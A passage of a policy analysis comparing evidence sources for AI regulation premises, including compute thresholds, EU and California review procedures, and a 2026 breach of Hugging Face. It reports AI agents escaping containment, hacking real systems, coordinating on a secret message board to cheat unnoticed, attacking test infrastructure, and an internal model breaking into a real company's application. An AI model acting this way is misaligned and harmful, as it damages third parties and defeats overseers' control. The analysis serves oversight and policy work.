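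The AI Office can also bring in outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes a second implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, which covers access to models and the selection of independent experts. The AI Office has held a workshop on how to judge such experts' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* page. Outside experts could relieve some of the pressure on the 36 staff, though AI Office staff would still have to choose them and act on their findings.

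A more fundamental criticism is that the AI Office starts from providers' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with its other powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

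The letter identifies a weakness. The provider calculates its own training compute, conducts the required safety tests and decides whether it has to notify the Commission. A company whose model is close to 10^25 FLOP has reason to choose the lower of two defensible estimates. The AI Office's discussions may expose mistakes, but they depend largely on what the company chooses to say. Even the questions about containment breaches relied on OpenAI and Anthropic to report their own failures.

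Fines for false or incomplete answers discourage lying only if the AI Office can detect it. If the maximum fine is 3% of turnover and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine for a false answer is at most 0.3% of turnover. A company might accept that risk to avoid delaying an important product.

The Commission's confidence in its structures does not fully answer this criticism, because a regulator can have adequate legal powers and still not know when to use them. The AI Office could improve its chances of knowing by comparing a provider's declared compute with its chip records, or by repeating a few of the provider's safety tests without notice. The panel could help design these checks, since its members include specialists in measuring compute and evaluating models. In the hypothetical case, an audit of the training records would show whether the model's training compute was below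 10^25 FLOP.

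## How the sources compare when tried on the same premises

The first table compares the sources on coverage, lag and measurement validity.

| Source | Coverage | Lag | Measurement validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | 3,731 public models, with compute figures for 38% | Days to months after release | Good for counting large models; compute is only a proxy for ability |
| Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons | Released models with enough test results | Weeks to months after release | Good for tasks with checkable answers, poor for other work |
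| Stanford AI Index | Many subjects, few individual dangers | A month to over a year at publication, then growing until the next edition | Depends on who supplied each figure |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Harm that reaches the press or that somebody reports | Days after disclosure | Good for single cases, poor for rates |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research on the most capable AI | Two months at publication; no update for ten months | Depends on the studies under review |
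| UN scientific panel | All non-military AI | Over two months for its first brief | Depends on the studies and disclosures under review |
| EU scientific panel | Any general-purpose model, one per alert | Unknown, since no alert is public | Potentially good for one model, because members can ask for company documents |

The second table shows which premises each source could contradict. "Directly" means the source's own records or investigations could do so. "Combined" means somebody would have to add data from elsewhere, and "second-hand" means the source could only report other people's evidence.

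| Source | Compute | Count | Pace | Testing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | Combined | Directly | – | – | – |
| Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons | Combined | – | Directly | Directly | – |
| Stanford AI Index | Second-hand | – | Second-hand | Second-hand | Second-hand |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Combined | – | – | Directly | Directly |
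| International AI Safety Report | Second-hand | – | Second-hand | Second-hand | Second-hand |
| UN scientific panel | – | – | Second-hand | Second-hand | Second-hand |
| EU scientific panel | Directly | Second-hand | Second-hand | Directly | Directly |

Evidence on the count premise comes almost entirely from one organisation, Epoch AI. If it stopped updating its database, the main alternative would be the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish, which omits any model that nobody has notified or designated. The control premise appears to have better sources, but the EU panel has published no findings, so in practice the direct evidence comes from incident records.

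### Does training compute still track capability?

Epoch AI called training compute "a useful proxy" for capability in May 2025, citing its link with benchmark scores. Compute figures inferred from scores cannot be used to test that link, but the accuracy check on the inference method can, because it used models whose compute was known. Epoch AI lists seven estimates from this check, covering six models that used between 7.2 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates would be useless if scores were unrelated to compute, but five of the seven are on the correct side of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The two errors are for the models closest below the threshold, at 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

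This supports a rough form of the compute premise. Compute separated models that were far apart but was unreliable for models within a factor of two of the threshold. However, the sample is only six models, all from 2024. None is a reasoning model, so the check does not cover the change that has weakened the premise most.

The first prominent evidence against the premise came from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at programming than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that training used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This evidence is weak because the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, the Claude figure comes from benchmark scores, and You was giving his impression of another company's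 opinion.

GPT-5 is a better case. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer estimates that continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5. The next table shows GPT-5 alongside the two models compared earlier.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
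|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below GPT-4.5's 6.4 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 |

If these figures are right, GPT-5 scored three points higher than Grok 4 with at most about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 would also fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while the less capable Grok 4 would be well above it.

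However, the compute estimates could easily be wrong. Epoch AI rates its figure for GPT-4.5 as low-precision, and Transformer notes that some estimates of xAI's largest training run are closer to 10^26 FLOP. If that applies to Grok 4, it may have used only 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, which is too small a difference to prove much. It would still have used 24 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, so the comparison with Kimi holds even if the estimate for Grok 4 is five times too high. The main weakness of that comparison is the suspicion that Kimi's developer optimised for benchmarks.

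OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as more capable than Sol. If "scale" refers to training compute, OpenAI used similar amounts to train two models of different ability, and a compute threshold would treat them alike. But "scale" may refer only to the number of parameters, in which case the two models could have used very different amounts of compute.

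#### A pause or a lasting change

Transformer attributes the smaller training runs of 2025 to a shortage of chips and the discovery of a cheaper way to improve models. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to commit around half of its chips to one run for three months, when it also needed chips to run experiments and serve customers. Training models to reason offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

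Both conditions may be temporary. Companies have since built much larger data centres. Spending on reasoning training also grew so fast that, in late 2025, Epoch AI's researchers doubted the growth could continue for much more than a year. You's forecast was that a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would not happen until 2027. If he is right, the most capable models will again be those that used the most compute, and 2025 will look like an exception.

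The way the laws count compute also supports the premise. Both laws count later training, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions, so a company that does more reasoning training moves closer to both thresholds.

#### The most capable or the dangerous

Whether the premise has failed depends on which models a legislature wants the threshold to identify. If it wants the most capable models of the moment, a threshold can work even if it misses a cheaply trained model that matches them several months later, so Kimi K2 Thinking is a weak counterexample.

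Kimi is a more serious problem if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers is still dangerous after a better model appears. Followers can catch up quickly. Epoch AI's July newsletter cites estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, for the open-weight model GLM 5.2. The estimates put it between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months earlier.

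Epoch AI adds that no open-weight model had yet reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models were such a large jump that the earlier gap may be a poor guide to how long others will take to match them.

Compute remains a reasonable first filter for models of the same generation whose compute differs by a factor of ten or more. The evidence does not support using a fixed compute threshold as a lasting boundary between dangerous and harmless models.

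### How quickly each source registered the Hugging Face breach

The control premise allows a cleaner comparison of lag, because almost every source could have recorded the same event. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) dates the incident to 11 July 2026. The database's editors inferred that date from Hugging Face's statement that the intruder had moved through its systems over the weekend before the company's announcement.

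Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The first entry in the OECD's monitor, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), followed on 20 July and did not name OpenAI. OpenAI accepted responsibility the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The OECD's second entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is also dated 21 July. An earlier version of the AI Incident Database's record, *インシデント 1604* (2026), includes a note that editors created it on 22 July.

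| Date in 2026 | Publication or event | Days after 11 July | Evidence on the control premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement | 5 | None, because nobody had identified the developer |
| 20 July | OECD monitor's first entry | 9 | None, for the same reason |
| 21 July | OpenAI's admission and OECD monitor's second entry | 10 | A confirmed failure of containment |
| 22 July | AI Incident Database's record and Epoch AI's newsletter | 11 | The same failure |
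| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | 46 | How the agents escaped |
| 21 September | UN panel's brief | 72 | An expert assessment of the causes |
| 25 September | Reconstruction by researchers at Parse | 76 | Further details of the attack |
| 9 October | EU panel's special meeting | 90 | No public finding |
| None by 5 December | International AI Safety Report and AI Index | At least 147 | None |

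The incident collections had entries almost as soon as OpenAI admitted responsibility. The entry in the OECD's monitor is dated the same day, and the AI Incident Database had one a day later. The OECD's entry may have gone online slightly after its date, since the monitor's software processes events that are one to four days old. Nearly all the delay came before the admission, so a regulator who wants earlier warnings would gain much more from faster disclosure than from faster databases.

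The lag is longer if it is measured from when OpenAI first lost control of its agents. According to a Washington Post report summarised in the AI Incident Database, agents used a secret message board to exchange ways of cheating in May and June, and staff didn't notice for weeks. *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, describes the board and is dated 6 August, 37 to 97 days after the agents used it. The harm to another company was public within a week, but the less visible failure that preceded it took much longer to emerge.

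#### Speed and accuracy

The AI Incident Database has one record of the breach, with 12 reports attached. The OECD's monitor has at least nine entries about it, dated from 20 July to 27 August. If the monitor split every event this way, its monthly average of 326 entries would represent about 36 events. Most events get far less press coverage, so the overall overcount is probably much smaller, but it will be largest for the events that matter most to a regulator.

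The entries also contradict one another. The text of OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July, which was after OpenAI's admission. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to a new mode that lets OpenAI's programming tool work for days without supervision, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to cybersecurity evaluations. The OECD labels all three summaries as AI-generated.

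The monitor can also make the opposite mistake of combining separate incidents. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) is a single entry covering incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A regulator could use the monitor to notice incidents, but would need the original reports to establish which company had lost control of which model.

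The AI Incident Database's editors have continued to improve their record. They added that the agents created nearly a million shortened links for the attack, tried to get past a test meant to block automated visitors, and tried to read Hugging Face's private Slack messages. They also note that some of these attempts may have failed. A regulator who read the record only in July would have missed these additions.

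#### Signs before the breach

None of the sources predicted the breach, but some had data on the abilities it required. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. In its 22 July newsletter, Epoch AI argued that experts should not have been surprised that such models could carry out the attack, which used at least three previously unknown security flaws. This argument deserves less credit than a forecast because it came after the breach, although it relied on existing test results.

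The newsletter also describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute that bears more directly on control. Staff had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. OpenAI's agents similarly attacked the systems around a test instead of completing it as intended. The AI Incident Database's rules would probably exclude the institute's case, because the error stayed inside testing.

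A high score on a hacking benchmark could not have contradicted the control premise, but it could have shown that a containment failure would be more serious. A regulator could reasonably treat such a score as a signal to require stricter containment, without waiting for an escape.

### When agreement is not independent

The AI Index, the UN panel and both forecasts of model counts all draw on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. An error in Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, for example, could spread to the AI Index's estimate of the model's carbon emissions, which depends on the number of chips and the training time. If the chip count were five times too high, the estimate of 72,816 tons would be five times too high as well. A reader who compared the AI Index with Epoch AI's data would find them consistent and might wrongly take this as confirmation.

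Some of the same people appear in several expert groups. Yoshua Bengio has a role in all three. *Panel Members*, the UN's biographical page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also describes him as co-president of the AI safety organisation LawZero. Balaraman Ravindran is a member of that panel and contributed to the second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, as did the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill.

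The overlap extends to the AI Index. Nestor Maslej, lead author of its 2025 edition, also helped write the second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. These overlaps mean that the experts have probably read the same studies and discussed them with one another, so a mistaken interpretation could easily appear in more than one publication. The overlaps do not suggest that the experts are wrong or coordinate their conclusions.

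The incident collections and the UN brief all rely on the two companies' disclosures for their accounts of the Hugging Face breach, although the UN panel also used METR's investigation. If OpenAI had named the wrong model, most of the later accounts would have repeated the mistake.

The most independent evidence may be the reconstruction that researchers at Parse, a San Francisco Bay Area start-up, published on 25 September using traces the agents had left behind. OpenAI responded that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. This agreement is stronger evidence than nine matching entries in the OECD's monitor would be, because Parse could have found traces that contradicted the company's account.

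A regulator comparing two sources can ask whether the second would have shown a different result if the first had been wrong. When Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both show faster progress, they pass this check fairly well because METR runs its own tasks, although some developers could have trained their models to do well on both kinds of test. The UN panel's chart does not pass, because it is a copy of Epoch AI's.

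### Models inside companies

All these sources offer little evidence about models that companies use internally before release, or never release. A regulator who consulted every source would still know almost nothing about the unreleased models now in use inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

In May 2025, Epoch AI considered it likely that the public knew about the largest models of the time and that smaller ones were more often missing. The public may still know about the largest models. OpenAI's internal model was comparable in scale to a public one, so adding it to the database might not have changed the record for training compute. But the internal model was more capable than the public one, so its absence from the capability index did matter.

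The incident records include another internal model besides the one in the Hugging Face breach. The AI Incident Database's *ai agent system developers* page lists an incident from 30 July 2026 involving an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude. During a hacking test that Anthropic ran with Irregular, the model failed to reach its fictional target and reportedly scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. It got into a real company's application using credentials from an exposed web page, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

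The fact that the model stopped is mildly reassuring about its behaviour, but it counts against the control premise because Anthropic's containment had already failed. If the model had not detected its mistake, nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic would have stopped it at that point.

Incident records are therefore the only public source here that regularly reveals unreleased models, and usually only after a model has affected somebody outside the company. An unreleased model that stays inside the company or escapes unnoticed leaves no record. Even a complete database of known incidents would be biased towards companies that monitor their systems well and disclose what they find.

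The gap also affects the pace premise. Suppose a company has an internal model six months ahead of the best public one. At the current rate of 14 points a year, it would score about 7 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that difference would raise an expected score from 20% to 52%. A legislature relying on the public trend could therefore be half a year behind, even if the trend is accurate for released models.

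Outside testers with access to models can narrow the gap. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken potentially harmful action against real people and organisations during its tests. According to a Transformer report quoted in the AI Incident Database, this included trying to trick people into adding malicious code to open-source software. The public did not have to rely on either developer to disclose this behaviour. However, the institute can test only models it can access, and its own environment had also failed to keep the agents off the live internet.

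### How evidence can change a threshold

Evidence against the compute premise can enter EU law through Article 51(3) of the AI Act. It requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers in the statute. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

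The Commission can use Article 51(3) without waiting for a scheduled review. The evaluation due in August 2028 covers only specific points, such as the headings in the list of high-risk uses and the system of supervision. The review of the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029, can lead to proposals for changing any part of it, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass them. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force. At that pace, a problem first identified in the 2029 review would probably not lead to a change in the law before spring 2030.

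The evidence does not clearly show whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. To catch Kimi K2 Thinking by compute alone, the Commission would have to lower it below 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. But Epoch AI concluded from its forecast that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. Lowering the threshold would repair the compute premise but weaken the count premise, and raising it would do the reverse.

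The same paragraph also lets the Commission add to the benchmarks and indicators for identifying models with systemic risk. This may be the better option, because the Commission could keep the compute threshold as a first filter and use capability tests to find models the threshold misses. It would then need to replace benchmarks as they become saturated, and could set out how in the same measure.

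California's Department of Technology assesses SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. SB 53 requires the department to consider how early a company can know that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

Those two criteria favour different measures. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, but outsiders often cannot check the figure. Outsiders can test a model's abilities once it is released, but the company cannot know the results before training. The current definition uses only planned compute to decide who has to prepare for the law's duties. A combined definition could also use test results to add models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

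The yearly assessment is much less useful for the control premise, because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Even if the department concluded that the Hugging Face breach was highly relevant, it would have no mandate under this procedure to recommend making such breaches reportable. Lawmakers can change the definition themselves, and Wiener's criticism of the narrower scope suggests that some would like to.

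Governments have instead responded to the breach mainly with investigations. Alabama opened one, according to the OECD's monitor, and the Commission sent its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. These can establish what went wrong at particular companies without anyone having to reconsider whether the rule rests on a false premise.

#### Official use of the sources so far

No official body seems to have published a decision that relies on one of these sources to change a compute threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 are both still in force, unchanged.

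The closest case is the study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI helped write it, so Epoch AI's expertise reached the Commission directly. The Commission's guidelines count compute much as the study recommended, though this does not prove that the study caused that choice. The guidelines left the threshold itself unchanged.

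More recent evidence has also reached EU officials. Uuk reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders, on 16 November 2026. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so it was relevant to at least the pace and control premises. The AI Board's meeting two days later included a similar review. Uuk does not identify the data behind either review or connect either one to a decision about the threshold.

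California's report, due on 1 January 2027, is the next scheduled review of a threshold in which an official body could use such evidence. The public comment period closed on 1 June 2026, so comments submitted on time could not have mentioned the Hugging Face breach. The department's staff can still consider later developments themselves, because the department must assess recent evidence.
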